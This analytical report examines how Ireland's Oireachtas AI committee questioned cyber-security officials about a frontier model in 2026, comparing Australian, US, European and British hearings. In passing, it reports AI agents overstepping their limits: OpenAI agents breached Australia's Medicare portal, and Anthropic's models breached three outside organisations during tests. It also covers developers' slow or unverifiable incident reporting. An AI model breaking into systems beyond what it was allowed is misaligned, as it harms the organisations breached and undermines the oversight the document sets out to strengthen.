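Richard Browne, the NCSC's director, answered questions about Mythos Preview in parliament on 14 April 2026, the day after the agency published its written statement on the model. Listeners at a hearing, unlike readers of a document, can ask the author of an assessment what it means. But witnesses improvise many of their answers, and most of the public hears only the few sentences quoted in news reports.

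### The committee and its powers

The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has 14 members from across the political spectrum, nine from the Dáil and five from the Seanad, the upper house. Malcolm Byrne, who chaired it until June 2026, called it "a learning space for all of us" in The Journal's *Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI*. The Dáil set up its committees for the current term on 30 April 2025, according to the Oireachtas. Seventeen of them shadow government departments, but the Oireachtas's *Orders of Reference and Establishment of Committees* lists the AI committee as one of two "special committees" set up for a limited time.

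The committee has 24 months to examine how Ireland develops, uses and regulates AI and to make recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. That period ends in late April 2027 if it began the day the Dáil acted. The remit is broad enough to include national security, but security was not an early priority. When Byrne introduced the first interim report in December 2025, his examples of future topics were health care, education, the creative industries and energy.

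The committee can recommend changes but cannot order a department or a company to make them, and it has limited means of forcing anyone to give evidence. Section 83 of the Law Reform Commission's *Houses of the Oireachtas (Inquiries, Privileges and Procedures) Act 2013* (2013) sets out committees' powers to obtain evidence, and later sections exempt certain evidence and deal with official secrets. A committee with these powers can ask a person to disclose documents on oath or make a written statement, as a minister explained in an answer the Oireachtas published in 2014, but it needs prior approval to compel anyone.

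Committees seldom compel witnesses to appear. BreakingNews.ie's *Committee seeks powers to compel Robert Watt to appear over Holohan row* describes how the finance committee had to apply for the power to summon the top civil servant at the Department of Health. One member said it was the first time they had needed to. There is no sign that the AI committee had to compel witnesses in April, when Browne appeared alongside Brigadier General Mark Staunton of the Joint Cyber Defence Command and Jason Kearney, who oversees emergency operations at the Department of Defence.

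### "Mythos is a risk"

Sinéad Gibney, a member of the Dáil for the Social Democrats, told Browne that "Mythos is a risk" and that its existence and its use by hackers endangered the State. Browne replied that Anthropic was not the risk. The issue, he said, was that the company "has demonstrated that this is possible". RTÉ's *New AI model not a risk to State* quotes both of them, but neither spelled out every step of the argument. With the missing steps added, Gibney's argument runs roughly as follows:

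1. Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software.
2. Irish public services run on such software.
3. Hackers may come to use Mythos.
4. Mythos is therefore a risk to the State.

Browne's argument has a different subject:

1. Anthropic has demonstrated that a model can find and exploit weaknesses.
2. Other developers can repeat what Anthropic has done.
3. Anthropic has given its own model to a small number of important companies, which use it to remove weaknesses from their systems.
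4. The danger therefore comes from the capability, whoever builds it, rather than from Anthropic.

Gibney was talking about a product, Mythos Preview, and Browne about a class of capability. If Anthropic had deleted every copy of the model, only the danger Browne described would have remained, because other companies would still have known that such a model was possible.

Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so the weakest step in Gibney's argument was that hackers might come to use it. But about 50 organisations had access, and a thief or a dishonest employee at any one of them could have misused it. Even a small chance of such misuse matters if the damage could be large.

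Browne relied on the unstated assumption that other developers could catch up. That was plausible in April because the model's skill had come from general progress in coding. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

The two conclusions are compatible, since Mythos Preview could have a dangerous capability and still be harmless because access to it is restricted. Gibney and Browne disagreed only about how much protection the restriction gave. It would have been useful to ask how likely the NCSC thought the model was to leak, and what it based that estimate on.

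If Anthropic's product is the problem, the State should ask the company who its customers are and how it guards against theft, but if the capability is the problem, the State should repair its own systems whatever Anthropic does. Browne's focus on the capability was more useful to Ireland, which has little influence over Anthropic's customers but can decide how soon its hospitals replace old servers. But this view can make a developer's conduct seem unimportant. Within months of the hearing, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Neither Gibney's argument nor Browne's covers this kind of danger, because it can arise without a hacker and depends heavily on how carefully a particular company works.

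### The headline

RTÉ headlined its report "New AI model not a risk to State - cybersecurity chief" and reported in its first sentence that Browne had denied the model was such a risk. His quoted words don't go that far. He said the danger did not lie in Anthropic's having created the model, which addresses where the danger comes from, not whether it exists.

| Claim | Subject | If Anthropic deleted every copy of Mythos Preview |
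|---|---|---|
| Gibney: "Mythos is a risk" | One product and the hackers who might use it | The danger ends |
| Browne: Anthropic has shown that this is possible | Any model with the same capability | The danger continues |
| Headline: "not a risk to State" | One product | There was no danger to end |

Browne may have rejected Gibney's claim more directly in words that RTÉ's article leaves out, but the headline fits badly with the rest of Browne's evidence. He told the committee that the implications of AI for cyber security were "both vast and inherently unpredictable" and that Ireland was in a race whether it chose to accept it or not. In RTÉ's *Cybersecurity chief to warn of 'vast and unpredictable' impact of AI*, a preview based on his prepared statement, he called AI a "generational change" and said the technical frontier was "leaping ahead every week".

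OECD's *Irish Cybersecurity Leaders Warn of AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, could have given a reader abroad the opposite impression of the same hearing. It describes the witnesses as warning that tools like Mythos could soon help states and criminals automate attacks. This is closer to the testimony than RTÉ's headline, but it leaves out Browne's point that important companies were using the model to repair their systems. A foreign agency that counted the headline and the entry as two Irish assessments would find a contradiction, although both were based on the same testimony.

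### The race between repair and attack

Keira Keogh, a member of the Dáil for Mayo, drew out the most detailed testimony. VideoParliament's *Keira Keogh* (2026) contains a machine transcript of the exchange that doesn't name the speakers. The summary above it credits Keogh with much of what the witnesses said, including a warning about a gap between organisations and an estimate of national readiness. But in the transcript, she asks the questions, and the person who answers refers to his own opening address. Midwest Radio's *Committee warned of AI cyberattack risks* (2026) confirms that Keogh asked Browne to assess the country's readiness. Anyone quoting the exchange should check the wording against the official parliamentary record.

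Browne said that attackers already had tools that could scan the whole internet for vulnerable systems. Other tools could carry out part of an attack, such as stages 7 to 15 of a 30-stage process, but people had to do the rest. Until the previous week, nobody had proven that an AI system could find a vulnerable computer and break into it by itself. Research published "as recently as last night" made this seem very likely.

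Browne probably meant UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview. If so, the test covered less than he described, because the model started with access to an undefended network. The test therefore supported his claim about the later stages of an attack, but not the claim that a model could also choose a target on the internet and break in. He allowed for some of this uncertainty by calling the full process "theoretically possible".

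He expected that organisations would receive so many fixes that they would struggle to install them all, and that attackers would look for the same flaws. Suppose a hospital installs a patch 30 days after its release, and attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into a working exploit. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. To get back to 10, it would have to install patches within 11 days of release, even as the number of patches grows.

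Browne's testimony described the danger more fully than the agency's written statement, which had left out exploits. The agency could have corrected the omission by adding a paragraph from the testimony to its advice.

Browne also said attackers were heavy users of AI tools and that some of what he described was "happening already". According to the transcript, Ireland had seen "multiple cyber-enabled attacks late last year". Every attack on a computer is "cyber-enabled", so he more likely said "AI-enabled". The difference matters because the OECD entry states that no incidents had yet occurred. The committee could settle this by asking the NCSC how many attacks it had in mind and how it knew the attackers had used AI.

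### Organisations that fall behind

In the longer term, Browne expected an "AI gap" to open between "the cyber-haves and the cyber-have-nots". Large organisations would buy the new tools and repair their weaknesses, and some would end up more secure than before. Smaller and poorer ones would fall behind. He hoped the next national cyber security strategy would include measures to help them.

The NCSC had already raised this possibility in its national risk assessment, and it became more plausible in April, when Anthropic gave its model first to some of the world's richest companies. But size alone does not determine who falls behind. A small firm that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider benefits, without doing anything, when the provider repairs its servers. A public hospital may have a much larger budget and still depend on an old machine that no supplier maintains. A strategy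 that defines the gap by company size would help some firms that are already fairly safe and miss some of the most exposed hospitals.

### Services without a legal basis and questions outside the remit

Browne told Keogh that the NCSC had already procured new services that dealt with "exactly the issues we're talking about" but could not launch them without legislation. He did not name the services or their cost in that answer. They may include the network sensors and threat assessments that the National Cyber Security Bill would authorise. Almost eight months later, parliament had still not passed the Bill. The services' dependence on legislation was probably the most useful fact in the hearing for a legislature, because the members could act on it themselves.

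Keogh also asked how hostile actors use AI to divide society, for example with fake profiles that stir up arguments online. Browne replied that this was "categorically" happening but that the NCSC had no statutory basis for dealing with it, and that even talking about it was "kind of outside of our remit". The NCSC does report on any foreign disinformation it comes across, and it watches for deepfakes because the same tools produce convincing phishing messages.

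Staunton added that the Defence Forces train the analysts in their security operations centre to recognise deepfakes. He referred the committee to the hybrid threats group led by the Department of Foreign Affairs for the wider problem. That group was not among the three bodies at the hearing, so the members did not learn what it had concluded. Staunton and Kearney said little about Mythos in the reported parts of their evidence. Kearney spoke of challenges "broader and more complex" than any before, and Staunton spoke of considering where AI might suit military work.

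### A score of about 60 per cent

Keogh asked what percentage Ireland would score if AI defence were an exam the next day. Browne first objected that nobody had written the questions and that "no-one even knows what the subject really looks like". According to the transcript, he then placed Ireland in "the 60 per centile", with "a strong 2-1". He warned that in two years everybody would need a first or would fail.

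An Irish 2:1 is an upper second-class degree, usually awarded for marks between 60 and 69 per cent, so a "strong" 2:1 would be nearer to 70 than to 60. A percentile instead ranks a state against others. A state at the 60th percentile does better than 60 per cent of other states, but its defences could still be poor if most of the others had worse ones. Browne was answering a playful question and had no reason to choose his terms carefully.

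More seriously, the score has no stated scale. He did not say which abilities he counted, how he marked them or how much weight each carried. If an assessor gave Ireland 80 for its existing programmes, 60 for the speed of patching and 30 for the NCSC's legal powers, the average with equal weights would be 57. It would rise to 63 if the programmes counted for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, and fall to 50 if the legal powers counted for half instead. Changing only the weights would therefore move Ireland between a 2:2 and a 2:1.

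An average also hides the weakest organisations, which an attacker can choose to target. Browne was also rating a system in which his own agency plays the leading part. A high score would reflect well on the agency and a low one would support a request for more money, so his interests could have biased the score in either direction. The agency's risk assessment had recently described gaps in the country's awareness of attacks, so "a fairly strong position" seems somewhat generous.

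Browne's answer still has some value as the judgement of a well-informed official. He thought that the country had a reasonable foundation and that what was adequate in 2026 would be inadequate by 2028. The number adds almost nothing to that judgement, and it can't show whether Ireland has improved, because a score of 65 next year might reflect better defences or just more optimism. The committee could learn more by asking each year for the median time hospitals take to install an urgent patch, the number of unsupported servers in essential services, and the share of those services that the NCSC's sensors cover.

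VideoParliament headlined the exchange "Ireland at 60% in AI cyber defence race" and wrongly attributed the estimate to Keogh. It also omitted Browne's objection that the exam did not yet exist.

### Academic evidence in April and a new chair in June

A week later, on 21 April, the committee heard from academics. VideoParliament's *Darren O'Rourke Urges Ireland to Tighten AI Risk Rules* (2026) again attributes the witnesses' advice to a politician. One witness, whom the transcript calls "Miss Pascal", argued that the EU's AI Act overlooks everyday products such as smart cameras, speakers and doorbells. Attackers could take over many of them at once because so many households own the same models. According to the transcript, she said that Article 15 of the Act defines high-risk systems, but the classification is in Article 6 and its annexes.

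She recommended that the government work with the NCSC on methods for testing AI systems and reporting incidents. She said companies had to report incidents but had no guidance on how to do so, or on how to tell whether the fault lay in the model, its training data or the way somebody used it. Her criticism was fair for a small manufacturer that builds someone else's model into a product such as a doorbell, but too strong for the largest developers, since the EU's code of practice sets out deadlines for them.

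Another witness, Professor O'Sullivan, told the committee that the AI Act did not address national security or military matters, and that the people most likely to use AI against Ireland would ignore the law anyway. He thought Ireland could use its good reputation to bring countries together for talks on AI security. Asked about technical expertise, he said Irish researchers were world leaders in many areas of AI and knew where to find help in the others.

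His confidence may be justified, but university expertise helps the NCSC only if someone arranges for the agency to use it. Within a week, the committee had heard from an agency that had been unable to test Mythos Preview and from researchers who considered their country strong in AI. The agency and the researchers could have started by testing open-weight models together.

Naoise Ó Cearúil replaced Byrne as chair in June. Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that he had worked in the technology sector for almost a decade, including several years in the AI industry. That experience should help him notice vague answers from witnesses. However, the Taoiseach appointed him, and both he and Byrne belong to the Taoiseach's party. The government therefore had a strong influence over who would lead the committee's questioning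 of government officials.

### David Hickton's evidence in October

David Hickton appeared before the committee on 6 October. As a US federal prosecutor from 2010 to 2016, he brought the first criminal charges against identified members of China's army for hacking American companies. He now directs a cyber policy institute at the University of Pittsburgh and is a visiting professor at Trinity College Dublin.

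David Hickton's evidence to the committee dealt with fraud against vulnerable people, unequal access to AI and AI skills, and disruption at work, according to ADAPT Centre's *David Hickton addresses Oireachtas AI Committee on cyber resilience*, although he was better placed than most witnesses to discuss how a state proves who was behind an attack. The centre, a research body that works with him on public education about cyber risks, says his main argument was that resilience depends on people and institutions knowing how to respond, as well as on technology.

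Hickton's divide concerns people who lack the skills or the means to use AI, while Browne's AI gap concerns organisations that cannot repair their systems fast enough. Training may help a pensioner recognise a cloned voice on the telephone, but it won't patch a hospital's server. Hickton's argument still applies to hospitals, because staff who know how to work on paper can limit the damage when a server fails.

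By the time he spoke, Australia had disclosed the intrusion into its Medicare portal, and OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models. These events gave the committee new reasons to call Browne back and ask whether he would revise his April answers. The Committee on Defence and National Security was also examining related questions that month, and the Oireachtas lists its sessions on cyber defence on 1 October and on emergency planning on 15 October. Having each department answer to its own committee suits the departments, but makes it less likely that one group of members will compare what the NCSC, the armed forces and the emergency planners say about the same model.

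### The third interim report

The committee's third interim report, published in November 2026, made 64 recommendations. Its subject was AI, truth and democracy, so it covered disinformation, which Browne had described as outside his remit. Most of the attention went to a proposed ban on smart glasses that can secretly film people, as in The Journal's *'Smart glasses' that can secretly record people could be banned*.

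*В Ирландия предлагат забрана на умните очила* (2026), by the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT, gave a fuller account of the recommendations. The committee wanted Ireland's Electoral Commission to have powers to investigate and counter AI interference in elections. It also proposed a rapid response protocol between the commission, the media regulator and the national AI office. In 2025 a fake news video carrying RTÉ's logo falsely announced that Catherine Connolly, a presidential candidate, had withdrawn from the race.

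These proposals concern security in a broad sense, since a hostile state could make such a video. They would give the Electoral Commission a clear role in a problem that the NCSC says it has no statutory basis to handle. None of the reported recommendations deals with models that find and exploit software flaws. The protocol could still serve as a pattern for responding to such models, because it would settle in advance which bodies have to act together in an emergency.

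Another proposal would make companies, and the people responsible within them, criminally liable for designing or releasing systems that can generate intimate images of real people without their consent. Such liability, based on what a system can do, would be hard to extend to cyberattacks. A developer can block intimate images and still sell a good image generator, but a model's skill at writing exploits grows out of its general programming skill. A law against models that can write exploits might therefore forbid most of the best programming tools, so lawmakers would do better to regulate safeguards and access.

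On 14 October, while the committee was finalising its report, *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) reported an allegation that some members had tried to weaken the text. The newspaper filed the article under social media and Elon Musk, whose platform X had carried intimate images generated with its Grok AI tool, so the dispute probably concerned technology platforms rather than the April security hearing. The published report still proposed criminal liability, so any attempt to remove that proposal failed. Finding out what else the members changed would require comparing the report with the earlier draft.

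### What the government did

The committee made its clearest recommendations on how the State should oversee AI in its first interim report. It based them on its first seven public meetings and published them four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The table compares some of these recommendations with Browne's requests in April.

| Proposal | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
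|---|---|---|
| Make the national AI office independent | Committee, December 2025 | The government created it as an independent statutory body |
| Make the AI Advisory Council permanent | Committee, December 2025 | The government disbanded the council |
| Keep a national register of AI risks | Committee, December 2025 | Unclear |
| Give the NCSC a legal basis for its new services | Browne, April 2026 | The Cabinet approved the Bill for publication, but parliament has not passed it |
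| Help organisations that fall behind on cyber security | Browne, April 2026 | The government had promised grants in February |

The committee may have influenced the decision to make the AI office independent, since the earlier plan was to house it in the Department of Enterprise. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had raised the same concern, so the committee does not deserve sole credit. The government ended the advisory council, which was the opposite of what the committee had asked. The committee had also called for an independent observatory to monitor the effects of AI and recommend responses. Such a body would be more useful now that the State has lost the council's outside advice.

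The risk register is the proposal most relevant to foreign frontier models. Mondaq describes it as a tool for the AI office to identify and monitor systemic risks across sectors. It could include an entry on AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, with a named author and a review date. The office would need the NCSC's help to write that entry.

The government's main cyber measures were under way before the April hearing. Its February digital strategy promised a new cyber security strategy in 2026 and a research centre. The Department of the Taoiseach also lists an update of the national plan for cyber emergencies, and grants for small and medium-sized firms and for organisations covered by the NIS2 directive. The grants would address part of Browne's AI gap. The digital strategy presents the promised National AI Cyber Risk Assessment as support for the secure use of AI in the public sector. An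 assessment limited to that purpose would not cover a criminal's use of a foreign model against a government department.

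## What other parliaments have asked of officials and developers

In April the Irish committee questioned officials and academics about AI and security. The reported witnesses included nobody from Anthropic, whose model had prompted many of the questions. Two other legislatures heard directly from developers in 2026. In Australia, executives answered questions publicly after one of their agents had broken into a government website, while in the United States companies briefed congressional staff privately.

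### Two Australian committees and one refusal

Two committees of the Australian parliament were already examining AI when the prime minister disclosed the Medicare incident on 24 September. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens was studying how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. Both houses had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, with 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members. Its remit covers national security, the economy and whether existing laws are adequate, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*.

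After the disclosure, the Senate inquiry wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither agreed to come. Both companies blamed short notice, as the invitation had arrived late the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Short notice is a plausible excuse for a chief executive in California, but Anthropic had also given it to the European Parliament in May. This time Anthropic asked for another date, while OpenAI said only that it would stay in contact about further hearings.

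OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the joint committee in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, writes that Altman declined to appear there. But Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, reports that the joint committee had not asked for either Altman or Amodei. Stan's account is probably right, because it distinguishes the joint committee's inquiry from the Senate's.

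Kwon came voluntarily. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia, but it cannot compel anyone in California to attend. The companies had reason to attend anyway, because they wanted things that only Australia could give them. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) describes their written submissions. Anthropic wanted copyright exemptions to train models in Australia, and it urged the country to adopt frontier models faster for defence. It also called for safety obligations on AI companies. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI, and joined Microsoft in warning that too much regulation would drive investment away.

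### What the developers answered on 6 October

Kwon opened with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to warn people even when it had only partial information. Members asked why nobody had contacted a minister. Kwon replied that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

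Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. This was the most useful answer for other governments. OpenAI had some interest in saying so, since it makes the company look more honest, and Australia's ministers had an interest in avoiding that conclusion. But the government's own systems had missed the intrusion for 84 days, so Kwon was very likely right.

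Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, a special envoy and former US ambassador to Australia. Orr said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. He added that it would have reported any such case "within a matter of days or sooner". On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations in tests going back to April. This doesn't contradict Orr, since nobody outside the company knows when it first noticed the breaches, but members could have tested his claim by asking when that was.

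Few of the answers can be checked by anyone outside the companies.

| Answer | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed because it wanted more facts | The dates of its messages to officials, but not its internal discussions |
| Australia might have missed the Medicare breach without the email | Services Australia's own logs and alerts |
| OpenAI reported a newer breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours | The time the warning arrived, but not the time OpenAI noticed the breach |
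| OpenAI had found no further Australian cases | Very little without the company's records |
| Anthropic had found no Australian cases | Very little without the company's records, although a victim's logs could prove it wrong |

If the claim about New South Wales is correct, it is better evidence of change than the apology. OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. Kwon attributed the improvement to an alarm that goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not.

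OpenAI also said it was using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That comes to about $3 per processor per hour, a believable price for renting such chips. Someone could have done this calculation during the hearing. It shows that the figures are consistent, but not that the search would find every intrusion. To judge that, members would have needed to know how many known incidents OpenAI had hidden among the records as a test, and how many of them the search had found.

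By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Press reports of the hearing don't name them, so an Irish member of parliament who followed the session would not know whether an Irish hospital or ministry had been warned. Kwon took no questions from journalists. The Irish committee could ask OpenAI how many Irish organisations it had warned, which would not reveal any victim's name.

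### What Australia's parliament learned later

The members questioned Kwon without the government's own emails about the incident, which a minister released only on 23 November, 48 days after the hearing. The press was reporting the joint committee's final report by the next day, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, so the emails almost certainly came too late to shape it. Information Age found from the emails that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready, a concern no company witness would have volunteered on the government's behalf.

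Australian parliaments can formally demand such papers through an order for the production of documents. The Point (2025) explains that either house can use one to require information from the government, but the government can resist. iTnews' *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy* reports that, in a dispute over the country's social media ban, the communications minister refused to hand over documents because releasing them would weaken the government's position in court. An order to the government also yields a developer's records only if officials already have copies.

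Soon after the hearing, on 12 October, the committee wrote to the prime minister, recommending that Australia place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia, Xinhua reported. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers, which it described as aligned with this advice. The committee's influence is hard to measure because the government had been studying similar questions in its rapid review since September.

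In November 2024 a Senate committee concluded that global technology companies lacked transparency about their models, TechRepublic (2024) reported. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. The 2026 committee got its answer in 29 days, probably mainly because a breach of Medicare's website had been in the headlines for weeks.

Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the inquiry's final report. None changes the law by itself. The final report also records evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access to models, even between close allies. The Europeans had already learned of this risk from ENISA's long wait.

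### Washington, the European Parliament and Westminster

Members of the US Congress work under better conditions because Congress can subpoena the largest Western developers and some congressional staff hold security clearances. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff classified briefings. A House subcommittee held a public hearing on 4 June, two days after the president's order on early access to models and eight days before the export directive.

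In a classified session, a company can describe an unpatched flaw or an attack that its model carried out in a test, which it could not safely do in the Sydney hearing room. However, foreign governments and the voters whose representatives employ the staff learn only that the briefing took place. They cannot tell whether anyone challenged the companies' claims.

The European Parliament debated the subject on 19 May. Members can use a plenary debate to press the Commission in public but not to cross-examine a developer, and Anthropic had declined the internal market committee's invitation to a hearing. Anthropic offered ENISA a model later that month. The debate may have helped, but negotiations were already under way and nobody has shown that it affected them.

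In the United Kingdom, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for an AI bill. A human rights committee is well placed to say which harms a law should prevent, but it has less reason to ask whether a particular model can get through a hospital's cyber defences. Henry de Zoete of UK AISI gave evidence more valuable to a small state when he told a House of Commons committee about a failure to get access to Mythos 5.1, an awkward admission for his own institute.

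### Summoning a company based abroad

A parliament's power over witnesses depends on where they are. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that Ted Kramer, an American software executive, had obtained in a lawsuit in California. The committee could only have requested them if Kramer had stayed in the United States, but he was visiting London. It sent a parliamentary official to his hotel with an order to hand them over, and he eventually did.

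OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff in Dublin, and an Irish committee could call them if it obtained approval to compel witnesses. But someone who runs European sales may know nothing about how the company tests its models.

Parliaments have therefore tried questioning companies together. The same month, members of nine parliaments, including those of Ireland and Singapore, questioned Facebook in London. Mark Zuckerberg refused to come, and the members left an empty chair for him beside the executive he had sent. The group met again in Ottawa and then in Dublin in 2019. A company finds it harder to ignore nine countries than one, but it still decides whom to send, and the members have to share the time. If 20 members divide three hours equally, each has nine minutes, including the answers, which is too short to pursue an evasive witness.

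When a Singaporean select committee questioned a Facebook executive in 2018, the minister K. Shanmugam pressed him on answers the company had given the British parliament a few weeks earlier. A small parliament can easily do the same with testimony from the 2026 hearings, for instance by asking OpenAI whether everything Kwon said about Australia also holds for Ireland. The drawback in Singapore's case was that a serving minister did much of the questioning, and a committee like that may question a company hard but is less likely to challenge the government.

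The European Parliament can also impose a small penalty on companies that refuse to attend hearings by taking away their lobbyists' access badges, as it did with Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024. This embarrasses and inconveniences a company that lobbies every week, but it doesn't produce testimony. It can also push the company's contacts with politicians into private offices, where the public sees even less of them.

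### Officials who have not tested the model

Richard Browne of Ireland's NCSC had to answer questions in April about a model his agency had been unable to test. A committee questioning an official in that position can ask what each judgement rests on, such as a developer's document, a foreign test or a conversation with an allied agency. It can also invite someone who has run the tests. If the British government agreed, a tester from UK AISI, which publishes its methods, could explain by video link what its simulated network leaves out.

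Australia's joint committee went further and proposed that independent evaluators work inside the developers with "employee-like access" to their systems. Labs that train their models elsewhere could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Australia adopts this, its officials may be able to tell parliament what an independent evaluator saw inside a company. But most of what evaluators see would be confidential, so members would hear selected conclusions without being able to read the notes behind them. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also come to share the staff's view of what is normal.

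The committee also wants to extend a protection for companies that report possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of what it had been required to tell certain authorities, although they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This should encourage companies to report earlier, but a company might also admit to serious carelessness and go unpunished. A parliament that accepts this protection should at least insist that the public eventually learns of the incident.

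### Evidence that must stay secret

Before the chief executives failed to appear, Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs Australia's Senate inquiry, said, "This can't all be done behind closed doors." Some evidence does need to be heard in private. A witness who explains in public which flaw an agent used also tells attackers about it, and an intelligence officer who says how much an ally knows about a criminal group may lose the source.

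Several countries give a few members of parliament access to secret information. The British Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses, hears most of its evidence in private and publishes reports in which asterisks mark the deleted passages. The prime minister has the final say over what is removed for security reasons.

New Zealand also has an Intelligence and Security Committee, whose scope includes the country's cyber agency because the agency is part of the GCSB. The prime minister normally chairs the committee, so the head of the government leads the scrutiny of the government's own agencies. The law bars the committee from inquiring into operationally sensitive matters, but the committee can hear the agencies' directors partly in public and partly in private. This is a sensible format for questions about a frontier model, because officials could describe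 the general danger in public and the affected systems in private.

Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects a committee of security-cleared people who are not sitting members to oversee the secret services, including the cyber agency NSM. They have more time than politicians and little reason to score political points. However, their main task is to check whether the services respected the law and people's rights, so they would be more likely to examine how NSM handled personal data than whether it overestimated a model. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, instead oversees the security services through a select committee of its own members.

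Ireland has no comparable committee of cleared members. Its parliamentary committees can meet in private, but an official who holds allied intelligence may still be unable to share it with them. This matters less for most questions about models, because facts such as how long hospitals take to install a patch or how many foreign tests an agency has read aren't intelligence secrets. A committee that meets in private could announce the date, witnesses and subjects in advance and publish an agreed summary afterwards. Without that summary, a company or agency can later claim that it informed parliament, and the members who attended cannot say what they were told.

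### Too few people who understand the tests

Most committees have a small secretariat whose staff move between subjects. They can read a 245-page system card, but may not know which of its tests matter. Some parliaments have set up offices to help. The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings for members of all parties. The Norwegian Board of Technology advises the Storting, and the Riigikogu has a Foresight Centre that studies long-term trends. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995, partly to save money.

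These offices explain a field well, but they work slowly. A careful briefing takes months to write and review, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. A parliament could ask its office for a standing guide on how to read a system card or a foreign test, and hire an adviser for a few days when a new model appears. In Sydney, an adviser could have suggested asking Orr how many of Anthropic's hundreds of millions of transcripts came from agents with internet access.

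An office like this also affects what members ask. If the researcher who writes the briefing leaves out a problem, members may not know it exists, and voters can't vote the researcher out. Publishing each briefing with the names of the people consulted would reduce this risk. The risk is greater when developers brief members themselves, because a committee with no expert of its own may adopt the company's framing without noticing. The April briefings in Washington let congressional staff learn about the subject and let the companies present their case ahead of a public hearing.

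### Subjects divided between committees

In Australia, the committee that wanted to question the chief executives was studying data centres and water, while the committee responsible for national security had not asked for them. OpenAI was therefore able to miss one hearing and send a witness it chose, Kwon, to the other five days later. No evidence suggests that the company planned this, and Kwon gave fuller answers than an unprepared chief executive might have. But a joint invitation from both committees would have given OpenAI less choice.

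The joint committee partly solved this problem, since it brought together both houses and most parties. It proposed a permanent parliamentary committee on AI so that members would keep what they had learned. A permanent committee would also help Ireland, where the special committee's term ends in spring 2027, while the defence and justice committees continue to cover parts of the subject.

A committee whose members must all agree can drift towards the government's position, though. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports a complaint by David Pocock, an independent senator, about the October letter. Before the committee sent it, an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy with several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared the committee was serving a political purpose. The chair, Jo Briskey of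 the governing Labor Party, and her opposition co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted it was working independently.

The news agency AAP saw the marked copy, so the adviser almost certainly read the letter early. It is less clear how much changed as a result, and Pocock himself said the chair had no time to consider the changes. Governments often see a committee's ideas in advance, which can make them more likely to act on them. But the prime minister's office should not have had a chance to edit this letter, because members were advising him on an incident in which his own government had taken nine days to pass on a warning. Pocock later wrote a dissenting report, which let readers compare his view with the majority's. A joint committee in Ireland would need the same right of dissent, because the governing parties would probably hold most of its seats.
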